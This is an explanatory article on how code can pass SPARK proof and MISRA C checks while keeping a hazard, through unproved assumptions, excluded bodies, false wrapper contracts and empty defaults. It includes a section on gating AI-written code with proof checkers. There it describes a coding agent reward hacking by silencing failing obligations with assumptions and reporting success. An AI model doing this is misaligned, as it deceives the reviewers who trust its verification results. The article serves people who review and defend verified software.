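# Code that passes SPARK and MISRA C checks but keeps the hazard

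## What SPARK and MISRA C check, and why both permit exceptions

SPARK and MISRA C are restricted versions of the programming languages Ada and C. Engineers use them to write software for aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices because the restrictions leave out constructs that often go wrong and make the rest easier for tools to analyse. SPARK's main tool, GNATprove, tries to prove mathematically that a program cannot fail in certain ways. MISRA C is a set of guidelines with no single tool for checking them. A project shows that it follows the guidelines by running analysis tools over the code and having people review whatever the tools cannot settle.

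SPARK and MISRA C exist to keep hazards such as arithmetic overflows and ignored sensor faults out of finished systems. Both also let engineers make exceptions to the rules, and code can pass every check and still contain the hazard. This now matters for AI too, because some researchers propose accepting AI-written code based on a checker's results.

### SPARK: contracts and proof

Ada catches many errors while a program runs. For instance, it raises an exception when an index falls outside its array. SPARK makes such checks before the program runs, and to make that feasible it excludes the Ada features that prevent this analysis. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a chapter of the manual from AdaCore, the company behind GNATprove, lists expressions with side effects and backward goto statements among the exclusions. Pointers are allowed only under an ownership policy, which gives each changeable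 piece of memory a single owner.

For every operation that could go wrong, GNATprove generates a proof obligation, a logical statement that must be true for the error to be impossible. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* works through the assignment `A (I + J) := P / Q`, which can fail in five ways. `I + J` can overflow, or it can fall outside the array's bounds. `Q` can be zero. `P / Q` can overflow if the smallest integer is divided by −1, or its result can fall outside the range allowed for the array's elements. GNATprove passes the obligations to an automatic prover. If the prover establishes all of them, no values of the variables can make that line raise an error.

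Proving that a program does the right thing, not just that it won't crash, requires a contract. The contract consists of preconditions that the caller must meet and postconditions that the subprogram (Ada's word for a procedure or function) must then satisfy. A University of Edinburgh course handout gives a contract for an integer square root. The precondition is that the input is not negative, and the postcondition is that the result squared is at most the input, while the result plus one, squared, exceeds it. These two inequalities allow only one result for each input but don't specify how to compute it.

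Contracts also allow GNATprove to analyse one subprogram at a time, which is how the method scales to large programs. When it analyses a caller, it assumes that the called subprograms meet their contracts and doesn't examine their code. It checks each of those contracts separately against the subprogram's body. The same handout has a procedure that calls `Increment` twice on a number at least two below the largest integer, so neither call can overflow. But GNATprove can prove the second call safe only if `Increment` has a postcondition, because otherwise nothing in the contract describes the number after the first call. Without the postcondition, the engineer gets a warning about correct code. The proper remedy is to add it, though there are quicker ways to remove the warning.

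AdaCore sorts the use of SPARK into five levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Level | What GNATprove establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | Nearly anything, run-time errors included |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, no unintended access to global variables | Overflows, bad array indices, wrong results |
| Silver | No run-time errors, except running out of memory | The program may compute the wrong thing |
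| Gold | Key integrity properties that engineers wrote as contracts | Any requirement that no contract states |
| Platinum | Contracts that cover the functional requirements in full | Mistaken requirements, false assumptions |

AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software and describes Platinum as rare, usually confined to small parts of an application. GNATprove uses the same command-line setting for Silver and Gold. The levels differ in how much the engineers specified in their contracts, so two teams can both report that GNATprove proved everything when it proved very different properties for each.

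### MISRA C: guidelines, tools and review

C gives checking tools far less information to work with. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) points out that the language standard does not fully define hundreds of behaviours. The main industrial safety standards therefore require or strongly recommend a restricted subset of C. MISRA C, the most widespread subset, began in the car industry in 1998 and spread to other sectors. The edition the paper describes has 175 guidelines; the 2025 edition has more than 220, according to Parasoft, a vendor of checking tools.

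One guideline forbids reading a local variable before the program has set it. Bagnara and colleagues give the example of a function that sets a pointer only when an engine is idle, but uses it either way. The engine is nearly always idle, so tests are unlikely to catch the mistake. When the engine is busy, the pointer holds whatever was left in memory, and an attacker who controls that leftover value can make the program call a function the attacker chooses.

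MISRA C guidelines are either rules or directives. A rule concerns only the source code, so a tool can in principle check it. A directive depends on something outside the code, such as a design document or a judgement. For example, no tool could determine whether a project has followed the directive "Run-time failures shall be minimized". Some rules are also undecidable, meaning that no tool can determine in every case whether code complies. MISRA (2020), in its document on what a claim of compliance must include, gives the rule about unset variables as an example. A function declares `x`, passes its address to a second function in another file, and returns `x`. Whether `x` has a value by then depends on what the second function does. A tool may only be able to report "possibly", and MISRA adds that the absence of a warning does not necessarily mean the code complies.

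Each guideline also belongs to a category that determines whether code may violate it. Mandatory guidelines allow no violations. A project may violate a required guideline only under a deviation, which is a documented and approved violation with stated precautions. Advisory guidelines are recommendations to follow as far as is reasonably practical, and violating one needs no deviation. A project can treat a guideline more strictly than MISRA does. It can also drop an advisory guideline if it records why, but it cannot downgrade a required one. The rule about unset variables is mandatory, even though no tool can fully check it.

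### Why neither can do without exceptions

A control program has to interact with things outside its own code, which the checkers cannot analyse. Standard C often has no syntax for accessing particular hardware, so embedded code relies on compiler-specific extensions. MISRA accepts this as a reason for a deviation. A SPARK program that calls an operating system calls C or assembly code, which GNATprove cannot analyse. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* treats such mixtures as normal and asks teams to record their assumptions about the other parts, then verify those assumptions by testing or review.

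Old code is another reason to permit exceptions. Rewriting a component that has run for years can introduce more defects than it removes, and MISRA tells project teams to weigh the defects a rewrite might add against those it would fix.

False alarms are another reason to permit exceptions. According to AdaCore, automatic provers typically prove 95% to 98% of run-time checks. In a program with 10,000 checks, that leaves 200 to 500 unproved, many of them perhaps harmless. Provers struggle particularly with multiplication, division and floating-point arithmetic. For each unproved check, someone has to write a proof by hand, test the code, or add a justification, which is a note in the source explaining why the message can be set aside.

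Some facts about how a program behaves don't follow from its code, so no prover can work them out. AdaCore's example is a counter that goes up by one with every tick of a device's clock. It would overflow if the device ran for long enough, but nobody keeps the device running that long.

Following the rules strictly can even make code worse. MISRA concedes that its guidelines against code that can never execute sometimes rule out defensive programming, in which an engineer tests for a condition that should be impossible in case a hardware fault causes it. Banning all exceptions to the rules would therefore make most real systems impossible to write and remove some useful protection from the rest.

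### Three routes past a checker

An escape hatch is a feature that makes a checker accept something it has not checked. Every escape hatch has a legitimate use, but these features also let hazards through in two different ways. Hazardous code can also get a clean report without using an escape hatch.

An engineer can supply a fact for the checker to take as true. In SPARK this takes one line:

`pragma Assume (Clock_Ticks < Natural'Last);`

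GNATprove accepts this statement without proof and uses it to prove that the addition on the next line cannot overflow. If the device runs for too long, the proof no longer applies and the counter overflows.

An engineer can also exclude code from the check. Marking the body of a subprogram as follows takes it out of GNATprove's analysis:

`SPARK_Mode => Off`

Callers still rely on the subprogram's contract, although nothing has shown that the body satisfies it. In C the nearest equivalent is a suppression, which is an annotation or setting that hides a tool's warning.

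Or the checker examines everything, and the code obeys the wording of the rule and nothing more. MISRA has a rule that every switch statement, C's way of choosing between several cases, must include a default for values that no case covers. The default has to contain a statement or a comment ahead of its closing `break`, and a comment is enough:

`default: /* no action */ break;`

If a switch over a sensor's status codes ends with a default clause that does nothing, the program will carry on after a fault code that the programmer forgot to handle. Adding such a clause is a rule-satisfying rewrite, a change that removes the checker's message but leaves the hazard. AdaCore calls this habit "pleasing the tools" and advises against changing a program only to get fewer messages.

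The routes differ most in how easily a reviewer can spot them. A reviewer can search a code base for `Assume` or `SPARK_Mode => Off` and read each instance. An empty `default` looks like ordinary C, and in many switch statements it is correct.

An honest gap in the specification is different from all of this. Suppose the square root function's author wrote the precondition but never got round to the postcondition. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, GNATprove then supplies the default postcondition `True`, which any result satisfies. A body that returns zero for every input passes at Silver level. The proof is sound, and nobody has assumed, excluded or disguised anything, but the missing property was never specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of building security software in SPARK with AI agents, reports a similar case, in which a proof was correct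 but nobody had specified the property that mattered. Deleting an existing postcondition because the proof kept failing would be a route past the checker. The final text may look identical in both cases, so the distinction depends on intent and history.

### The proposal to gate AI-written code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the plainest case for letting a checker decide which AI-written code may run. It argues that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed the technique in a 1998 thesis, for much more modest purposes. In the 2023 proposal, an AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", and humans, with AI assistance, keep charge of the specification.

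The argument for this is that checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof system. A false theorem has no valid proof, however clever or malicious the author, so nobody needs to trust the author.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a wider research programme on the same basis. A verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world, judging it against a specification and a mathematical model of the environment. In one worked example, a language model translates C into a safer language, with a guarantee that the new program is equivalent to the old one and free of specified classes of vulnerability. *Affirmative safety* (2024) more tentatively suggests that regulators could demand formal verification of powerful AI systems, and that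 proof-carrying code may be needed to show that AI-generated code is safe to execute.

SPARK is about as close to such a gate as industry has come. Keeping the AI away from the checker is not enough, because the lines that supply an unproved fact, or exclude a subprogram from checking, sit in the same source files as the code. A coding agent (a language model that edits files, runs tools and revises its work over many steps) can write `pragma Assume` without access to GNATprove. A gate could reject every file that contains such a line, but it would then also reject the clock counter and the device driver, and it would still pass the empty default.

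Dalrymple and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to specifications of harm. It applies just as well to a checker's report. A model rewarded for clean reports has an incentive to produce them by whatever means the language permits. If it does so without removing the hazard, it is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Engineers with a deadline feel some of the same pressure. The open questions are whether code generators rewarded for passing checks pass them without removing the hazard more often than engineers do, and how much a pass should then count towards accepting the code.

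## Assumptions the SPARK prover accepts without proof

GNATprove treats whatever an engineer states in a `pragma Assume` as true, even if it is false. A pragma is an instruction to the compiler or another tool, written in the source file. A wrong assumption can therefore turn a correct warning about a hazard into a proof that the hazard is impossible.

### How an assumption changes a proof obligation

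A proof obligation has a goal, G, such as "this addition does not overflow", and a context, which is the set of facts available to GNATprove at that point from the precondition, the variable types and the earlier statements. The prover must normally show that G follows from the context alone, but after an assumption A, it only has to show that G follows from the context and A together.

Kansas State University's *Assert and Assume* teaches, alongside the assume statement, that "A implies G" in logic means the same as "not A, or G". If A is false, the implication is therefore true whatever G is. So if an engineer writes `pragma Assume (False);`, the prover accepts every check after it on the same path, including those for a division by zero or a postcondition that nobody has implemented.

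AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* illustrates this with a procedure that takes any integer `X` and contains two lines:

`pragma Assume (X > 0);`

`pragma Assert (X > 0);`

GNATprove tries to prove the condition in a `pragma Assert` but accepts the condition in a `pragma Assume` without proof. Consider a subprogram with no precondition on `X`, whose first line is an `Assume` that is false when `X` is zero and whose second line is an `Assert`. Callers can pass zero, but GNATprove reports the `Assert` as proved and prints nothing about the `Assume`. If the first line is an `Assert` instead, GNATprove reports that it might fail, gives `X = 0` as an example and suggests adding a precondition.

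GNATprove uses the assumptions in a subprogram's body to prove its postcondition, and the proofs of its callers then rely on that postcondition. A caller's proof can therefore depend on an assumption that appears nowhere in the caller's own code. AdaCore suggests using this deliberately when several places need the same fact. The engineer puts the assumption in a small procedure, states the fact as its postcondition, and calls the procedure wherever the fact is needed, so reviewers have a single assumption to read.

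Dafny and Verus, two other systems for proving programs correct, have assume statements that work in much the same way.

### Setting aside a single message

`pragma Annotate` is the more limited tool. It leaves the proof obligation as it was and records that someone has reviewed the message. AdaCore's example comes after a statement that divides `X + Y` by `X - Y`:

`pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive, "divide by zero", "reviewed by John Smith");`

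GNATprove matches the words "divide by zero" against the text of its message and suppresses that message. It would still report that `X + Y` might overflow. `False_Positive` means that the check cannot fail, while `Intentional` means that it can fail but the engineer does not consider this a bug. The choice is for human readers and does not affect the analysis.

An annotation can cover more code than its author intended, because one placed after a loop applies to the whole loop, and one placed directly after a subprogram's body applies to the whole subprogram. But it only suppresses messages that match its pattern, whereas an assumption can help prove any number of later checks of any kind, including checks on code added years afterwards. AdaCore therefore recommends `Annotate` for simple run-time checks.

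An annotation that wrongly justifies a check message can hide later failures. At each point in a program, GNATprove assumes that every earlier check on the path succeeded, even those it could not prove. Suppose a program computes `(X + Y) / (X - Y)` and, on the next line, `100 / (X - Y)`. GNATprove reports only the first division, because an execution in which `X` equals `Y` should already have stopped there. If an engineer wrongly justifies that message, there will still be no message about the second division.

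An engineer can introduce an assumption without writing `pragma Assume`. If they write `pragma Assert (P)` for a condition GNATprove cannot prove, then justify the resulting message with `Annotate`, GNATprove still uses `P` to prove later checks, just as it would after `pragma Assume (P)`. A reviewer who searches only for `Assume` would miss this assumption.

`Assume` is safer than an annotation that suppresses the check message when a call's precondition might later become stricter. Suppose the precondition holds but GNATprove cannot prove it, so the engineer states the missing fact as an assumption. If a colleague later makes the precondition stricter, that fact may no longer be enough, in which case GNATprove will report a failure at the call. The annotation would continue to suppress that message.

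### A clock counter that overflows after 248 days

AdaCore's clock counter belongs to a procedure called `Next_Tick`, whose body has two lines:

`pragma Assume (Clock_Ticks < Natural'Last);`

`Clock_Ticks := Clock_Ticks + 1;`

`Natural'Last` is the largest value of Ada's type for non-negative integers. The second line is safe if `Clock_Ticks + 1` is at most `Natural'Last`. For whole numbers, this is the same condition as the one in the first line, so A and G are equivalent and the proof establishes nothing beyond what the engineer assumed.

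The pragma in the full example also includes a text string giving the reason that the device runs so briefly that the counter always stays below 1,000. GNATprove does not analyse the string. The condition allows values up to about two billion, so it assumes far less than the reason would support. This is good practice, as AdaCore advises engineers to assume only what the code needs to work.

How long the assumption stays true depends on the clock's tick rate. With a 32-bit counter, `Natural'Last` is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The counter reaches that value after about 24.9 days at 1,000 ticks a second, or about 248.6 days at 100 ticks a second. A device switched off every night will never reach it, but equipment that stays on for months could.

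In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least once every 120 days. The directive (Federal Register, 2015) concerns the units that control the aircraft's generators. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all enter this mode at once, even in flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, and the crew could lose control. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA considered the risk serious enough to skip the usual period of public comment before the order took effect.

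The FAA did not give the counter's size, its tick rate or the programming language. A signed 32-bit counter running at 100 ticks a second is a plausible guess at the cause, because it would overflow after about 248 days, but an unsigned 32-bit counter at 200 ticks a second would take just as long. The directive also contains no sign that the developers used SPARK or wrote down an assumption about how long the units would run. The case does support the worry behind `Next_Tick`, that "nobody leaves it on that long" may be untrue of real equipment.

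It also shows a limit of redundancy. An aircraft has several generator control units so that it can survive the failure of one, but units that run the same software and start together will reach its time limit simultaneously.

The 120-day rule kept the counter far from its limit without changing the software. If the guess of 100 ticks a second is right, the counter would reach about 1.04 billion before each restart, slightly under half its maximum. A second order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave operators 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software in all six of each aircraft's units. Operators could stop the regular power-offs once they had installed it.

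One obvious repair for `Next_Tick` is a 64-bit counter, which at 100 ticks a second would take nearly three billion years to overflow. GNATprove still could not prove the addition safe, because nothing in the code limits how long the device runs. The engineer would need the same assumption with a different type name, and GNATprove would again report success. This assumption would hold for the life of any device, whereas the 32-bit version becomes false after about eight months. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know the counter's size, the tick rate and how people use the device.

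### What the pragma does when the program runs

GNAT, the Ada compiler in GCC, treats `pragma Assume` like an assertion, according to GCC's *Pragma Assume*. If assertions are enabled, the program tests the condition and raises an exception when it is false. Assertions are disabled by default. Engineers can enable them all with the compiler switch `-gnata`, or set a policy for each kind of assertion.

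| Policy | What the program does at an assumption | What GNATprove does |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Tests the condition and raises an exception if it is false | Uses the assumption |
| Ignore (the default) | Nothing | Uses the assumption |
| Disable | Nothing | Skips the assumption |

GNATprove treats execution as stopping at a false assumption, so it does not analyze what happens next. AdaCore points out that this is accurate only if the program tests its assertions when it runs. A default build does not test them, so the program continues past the false assumption and performs the addition.

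Ada's overflow check might still catch the error, unless the team has removed it. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of a published process for writing vehicle software in SPARK, allows teams to compile proved code without such checks, on the grounds that GNATprove has shown they can never fail. For `Next_Tick`, that proof holds only if the assumption is true. With both checks removed, nothing in the program would detect the overflow, and the counter would probably wrap round to a large negative number.

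Turning assertions on would not make the device safe either. The program would raise an exception just before the overflow, and an unhandled exception would still stop the control unit. In 1996, an unhandled exception led to the loss of Ariane 501, the first Ariane 5 rocket.

Assertions are more useful during testing. NVIDIA requires teams to rebuild their unit tests with `-gnata`, so that a false assumption makes a test fail, and bans the switch outside the testing steps because the checks can slow the program considerably. But a test that lasts a few minutes will not expose a 248-day limit unless someone starts the counter close to its maximum, which an engineer who believes the assumption has little reason to do.

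The Disable policy can also stop GNATprove from checking an assertion. AdaCore gives the example of a procedure that subtracts one from a positive number and has a postcondition requiring a result greater than two. Under Ignore, GNATprove warns that the postcondition might fail, but under Disable it skips the postcondition without warning. AdaCore says to reserve Disable for assertions that will not compile.

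A reviewer could also use the same policy to find the checks that depend on assumptions. If the reviewer disables only the assumptions and runs GNATprove again, it should report a message for each of those checks.

### Legitimate uses and their safeguards

GCC's documentation describes pragma Assume as a way to state facts about the external environment, which someone must establish by looking outside the program. Its example is an assumption that a certain integer type has at least 64 bits. AdaCore gives the example of calling a search routine that GNATprove cannot analyse. After the call, the engineer adds an assumption that the result is either zero or the item's position in the array, as the routine's documentation states. Reviewers can compare that one line with the documentation, which is easier than checking several annotations scattered through the code.

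The pragma works equally well when the code is wrong. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six reasons why a proof might fail, including incorrect code, a missing contract and a prover that runs out of time. A strong enough assumption will remove the message in all six cases. Engineers are supposed to find out which reason applies before choosing a remedy, and AdaCore itself suggests an assumption for some checks that no prover can prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a coding agent that silenced failing obligations with assumptions and reported success, until a human reviewer noticed.

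The main safeguard is therefore review by someone other than the author. AdaCore lists review of every justification, whether by `Assume` or `Annotate`, as one of the conditions for trusting GNATprove's results. In NVIDIA's process, reviewers search the source for `pragma Assume`. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* requires them to confirm that each condition is as small as possible, has its own identifier, and comes with a reason why it will always be true. The reviewer must also be convinced that there was no straightforward way to avoid the assumption. Each assumption must link to tests that support it.

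NVIDIA's process also gives engineers a practical reason to look for a proof before adding an assumption. Its *Terminology* defines "clean SPARK" as code with none of the constructs that need this kind of manual review. If a unit is clean and all its safety requirements are formal contracts, the team does not have to measure how much of the code its tests exercise. A single `pragma Assume` makes the unit no longer clean. For software at the highest automotive safety level, the team then has to meet the process's strictest coverage requirements, except for any code it can show to be fully verified.

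GNATprove's machine-readable output lists the file, line and subprogram of every `pragma Assume`. An automated check on AI-written code could compare this list before and after a change and send any new entry to a person. It would also have to look for justified messages, because an `Assert` justified with `Annotate` can also introduce an unproved assumption.

None of this shows whether an assumption is true. A software reviewer may accept "the device never runs that long" without knowing how long an airline leaves its aircraft powered. Someone from maintenance might be the most useful reviewer for `Next_Tick`.

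### Vacuous proofs and the warnings that catch some of them

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds only because its assumptions are contradictory or its specification requires nothing. Contradictory assumptions can arise by accident, even though few engineers would seriously write `pragma Assume (False)`. For example, one engineer might assume that a sensor reading is at least 10, and another might assume later in the same procedure that it is below 5. Each assumption looks reasonable by itself, but together they let GNATprove prove anything that comes after the second.

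If an engineer runs GNATprove with `--proof-warnings=on`, it looks for such contradictions and warns about preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false, and about code that no execution can reach. These warnings are off by default because each property checked needs an extra call to a prover, which takes about one second. A program with 500 such properties would need a little over eight extra minutes, which seems acceptable for critical software.

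Even a careful process may leave proof warnings out of its final check. NVIDIA's *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* lists the switches a team may use in the official GNATprove run and prohibits all others. `--proof-warnings` is not on the list, although developers may use it in their everyday work.

The warnings also cannot detect an assumption that is false only on some inputs. The clock counter's type, `Natural`, has 2,147,483,648 possible values, and the assumption is false only for the one at which the counter overflows. GNATprove does not report a contradiction because the assumption is true for every other value. The assumption `X > 0` is false for slightly more than half of all integers, and it would also pass without a warning. In both cases, the proof holds only for inputs that satisfy the assumption.

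GNATprove may also miss some contradictions. No two positive whole numbers satisfy `X * X = 2 * Y * Y`, because the square root of two is irrational. An automatic prover might not prove this within a second, and GNATprove would then give no warning.

Contradictory preconditions are a second source of vacuous proofs. GNATprove assumes a subprogram's precondition is true when it analyses the body. If the precondition of the integer square root required the input to be both at least zero and below zero, a body that always returns zero would satisfy the contract, because no input could make it fail.

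Preconditions have a protection that assumptions lack, because GNATprove checks them at every call it analyses. It cannot prove this precondition at any call unless the caller's own context is contradictory, so the mistake will normally show up as a failed check at the first call analysed. The mistake can survive if GNATprove analyses no calls to the function. For example, a team may prove the function's library separately, or the callers may be written in C. AdaCore tells teams to check by other means that unanalysed callers satisfy the preconditions. A default build does not test preconditions at run time, so the call would go ahead and return zero.

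A precondition can also be too narrow without being contradictory. If it restricts the input to 1, 2 or 3, an integer square root function that always returns 1 is correct. GNATprove will prove it and report no problem, even with proof warnings enabled. A C program that ignores the precondition and calls the function with 10,000 will also get 1.

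## Code excluded from SPARK proof and the wrappers around it

A program that reads a sensor or calls a C library contains code that GNATprove cannot analyse. Engineers usually put such code in a wrapper, a subprogram with an ordinary SPARK contract. GNATprove uses the contract to prove the code that calls the wrapper, but does not check that the code inside the wrapper satisfies the contract. AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code* compares this to `pragma Assume`, because if the code inside breaks the contract, any or all of the proofs about the rest of the program may be invalid.

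### Switching the analysis on and off

Engineers use the `SPARK_Mode` setting to choose which code GNATprove analyses. Code marked `On` is analysed and must obey SPARK's restrictions. GNATprove skips code marked `Off`, which may use any feature of Ada. According to AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Aspects and Pragmas*, the third value, `Auto`, also leaves code unanalysed, but GNATprove works out whether SPARK code may refer to it. `Auto` is the default, and engineers can write it explicitly only in a configuration pragma, which covers a whole file or project.

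A subprogram's declaration, which includes its contract, and its body can have different settings. A package, Ada's unit for grouping related code, has four sections that can be set separately: its public declarations, its private declarations, the declarations in its body, and the statements that run when the program starts. Engineers can write `On` only at the outer level of a program, never inside a subprogram's body. Inside a body, they can exclude a few awkward lines by moving them into a small nested subprogram and setting its body to `Off`.

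If one section of a subprogram or package is `Off`, later sections cannot be `On`, and neither can anything nested inside the excluded section. A subprogram can therefore have a SPARK declaration and an excluded body, but not the reverse. A single `Off` at the top of a package body excludes every subprogram in it.

Searching the source for `SPARK_Mode => Off` will not find all the excluded code. In one of AdaCore's examples, a procedure marked `On` calls `Sub_Action`, whose postcondition is that its output is true, and then asserts that the output is true. GNATprove proves the assertion from the postcondition but never analyses the body of `Sub_Action`, because the body is marked neither `On` nor `Off`. The body happens to be correct, but GNATprove would report the same result if it were wrong. A project's settings file can also exclude whole source files without any marking in those files.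 If excluded code uses a generic, Ada's form of code template, GNATprove ignores any `On` written in the template.

### A sensor wrapper with a false contract

Suppose a controller opens a valve by an amount that depends on how full a tank is. A sensor puts the level in an eight-bit hardware register, which can hold any number from 0 to 255. A working sensor gives a percentage from 0 to 100, and a disconnected one gives 255. The engineer writes this wrapper:

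```
procedure Read_Level (Level : out Integer)
  with Post => Level in 0 .. 100;

procedure Read_Level (Level : out Integer)
  with SPARK_Mode => Off
is
begin
   Level := Integer (Level_Register);
end Read_Level;
```

The first two lines are the declaration, which GNATprove reads. The rest is the body, which it skips. The controller is in SPARK. It calls the wrapper and uses the result to look up a setting in `Valve_Table`, an array with indices from 0 to 100:

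```
Read_Level (Level);
Opening := Valve_Table (Level);
```

To prove the second line safe, GNATprove has to show that `Level` is from 0 to 100. It has no information about the register, but after the call it assumes the wrapper's postcondition, which guarantees that range, so it reports the array access as proved. When the sensor comes loose, `Level` becomes 255 and the program tries to read 155 places past the end of the array. If the compiled program still contains Ada's index check, it raises an exception. If the team has removed the checks from proved code, as NVIDIA's process allows, the valve opens by whatever number is in that part of memory.

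GNATprove would have warned that the postcondition might fail if the engineer had included the body in the proof, and it would have warned about the array index if the engineer had left out the postcondition. An engineer could still write this code by honest mistake, for instance by reading the normal range in the sensor's data sheet and missing the fault value.

Making the contract true does not necessarily remove the hazard. The body could replace every reading above 100 with 100, which would make the array access safe, but the controller would then treat a disconnected sensor as a full tank. *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty, 2017) describes this problem in SPARK software for an unmanned aircraft that brings weather instruments back from the stratosphere. Almost everywhere the software forced a value into its permitted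 range, it hid a case that it needed to handle, such as a GPS receiver sending faulty positions.

A better wrapper would have a weaker postcondition that gave the range as 0 to 255, which is all that an eight-bit register can guarantee. GNATprove would then report the array access as unproved until the engineer handled readings from 101 to 255. The code for handling a faulty sensor would therefore be in the part of the program that GNATprove analyses.

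### Postconditions that nothing can satisfy

Suppose someone mistakenly writes the postcondition as `Level > 100 and Level < 0`. No integer satisfies this, so GNATprove can prove every check after the call, as it can with contradictory assumptions. It would normally find the mistake when analysing the wrapper's body, but the engineer has excluded the body. Proof warnings, if enabled, might reveal that the code after the call is unreachable.

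An impossible postcondition can be correct. *Explicit Assumptions*, by Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, says that a subprogram respects its contract if the postcondition holds whenever the precondition holds and execution reaches the end of the subprogram. A routine that halts the processor never reaches its end, so it satisfies any postcondition, including `False`. A tool that rejected every impossible postcondition would reject that routine too.

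Becker and colleagues found that a contradictory postcondition could affect checks before the call as well. In their example, a function takes an integer `X`, and its postcondition requires the result to be `X + 1`. If `X` is the largest integer, no such result exists. The caller sets a variable to the largest integer, adds one to it, and then calls the function. The addition is certain to overflow, yet GNATprove reported its overflow check as proved. The tool had turned the postcondition into a general rule that contradicted the limits of the integer type, and it used that rule throughout the caller. It did warn that the postcondition itself might overflow, so an engineer could have found the mistake from that warning, but not from the messages for the caller.

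### What excluded code has to guarantee

AdaCore publishes the assumptions behind GNATprove's results. One of them, `ADA_SUBPROGRAMS`, covers subprograms that SPARK code calls but GNATprove does not analyse. Its main requirements are as follows.

| What GNATprove assumes about the excluded body | How a body could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Its postcondition holds when it returns | It returns 255 instead of a percentage |
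| It gives every output a value within the range of its type | It returns early after a communication error and leaves the output unset |
| It changes only the variables that its contract allows | It also resets a global alarm limit |
| It creates no hidden aliases, meaning extra names for the same memory | It returns a pointer to data that the caller can also change under another name |
| It raises no exceptions except those in its contract | A failed range check raises an exception that the caller does not expect |
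| It finishes, if its contract says that it will | It waits for ever for a sensor that has lost power |

Aliases matter because GNATprove assumes that changing one variable does not change the others. If a program checks that a limit is at most 100 and then changes a different variable, GNATprove assumes the limit is still at most 100, but a hidden alias can cause the second step to change the limit too. The requirement on ranges is easy to miss because it applies even to a wrapper with no postcondition. If `Level` had a type with the range 0 to 100, GNATprove would assume its value was in that range after the call, even though an unchecked conversion in the body could produce a value outside it.

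GNATprove makes a stronger assumption about termination when it has less information about a procedure. According to AdaCore, GNATprove does not assume that a procedure terminates if its body is in full Ada and it has no termination contract. If the procedure has no body that GNATprove can read, GNATprove normally assumes that the procedure terminates.

When excluded code calls a SPARK subprogram, it must pass initialised values and avoid aliases that SPARK forbids, as well as satisfying the precondition.

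Becker and colleagues describe a case in which code outside the proof made a proved result false. GNATprove had shown that a procedure for processing a glider's gyroscope readings was free of run-time errors, but the procedure occasionally raised an exception when the glider had been lying level and still on the ground for some time. A multiplication had produced about −8.7 × 10⁻⁴¹, a number so close to zero that computers store it in a special format. The proof depended on the target supporting this format, and the processor did support it. But the Ada run-time system, the library that supports a compiled program, contained a setting that wrongly marked the format as unsupported, so a validity check failed. An exception in the glider's flight-critical task would have reset the whole system.

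### Testing what the proof takes on trust

Kanig and colleagues describe how an industrial project dealt with these assumptions. One of its programs, a user interface, had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of MISRA C. The project listed what the SPARK code assumed about the C code and chose a way to verify each assumption. MISRA C checks covered uninitialised variables and side effects, unit tests covered run-time errors, and contracts needed both review and tests. For example, the SPARK code that set the colour of an "off" button relied on a C function to set an error status on every call. A review checklist required C functions to set such outputs in all cases, so the function began by setting the status to "OK".

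The method worked reliably, but keeping the evidence up to date through several redesigns of the interface took a lot of time and paperwork. The method also required experts who knew what the SPARK tools assumed. Kanig (2014) pointed out that engineers cannot check an assumption by other means unless they know about it.

Kanig and colleagues therefore proposed that verification tools print the assumptions along with the results, in this form:

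A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C

C is a claim, such as "the valve controller has no run-time errors", and each A is an assumption behind it, such as "`Read_Level` respects its contract". C is called a claim because nothing is guaranteed until someone has verified the assumptions. Once a project has collected all these implications, a tool can list the unverified assumptions and trace the consequences of a false one. If a test shows `Read_Level` returning 255, the tool can identify the controller's proof as unsupported, along with every proof that depends on the controller.

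The proposal is to check a trusted contract with unit tests that run with assertions enabled. This is possible because contracts in current SPARK are executable, unlike those in SPARK 2005. A test that simulates a disconnected sensor would fail as soon as the wrapper returned, but tests with a working sensor would all pass. For `Read_Level`, a team could simulate all 256 values of the register. A wrapper with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so the team could test only a tiny fraction of them.

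A tester also learns little from postconditions about aliases or unexpected changes to other variables, and the paper suggests static analysis and review for these. It does not specify how much testing would be enough to show that excluded code always satisfies the preconditions of the proved code it calls. Tests are therefore weaker evidence than the proof they replace, but much better than leaving the contract unchecked.

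### Keeping track of exclusions

GNATprove now offers part of what the paper proposed. With the switch `--assumptions`, it writes a list of remaining assumptions to its results file. For a called subprogram that it has not fully verified, it can list the assumptions that the subprogram has no effects beyond those in its declaration, has no run-time errors, and satisfies its postcondition. AdaCore describes the list as partial. The list omits assumptions about callers, so it doesn't show that a C program calling proved code needs checking. It also has no separate entries for aliases or termination.

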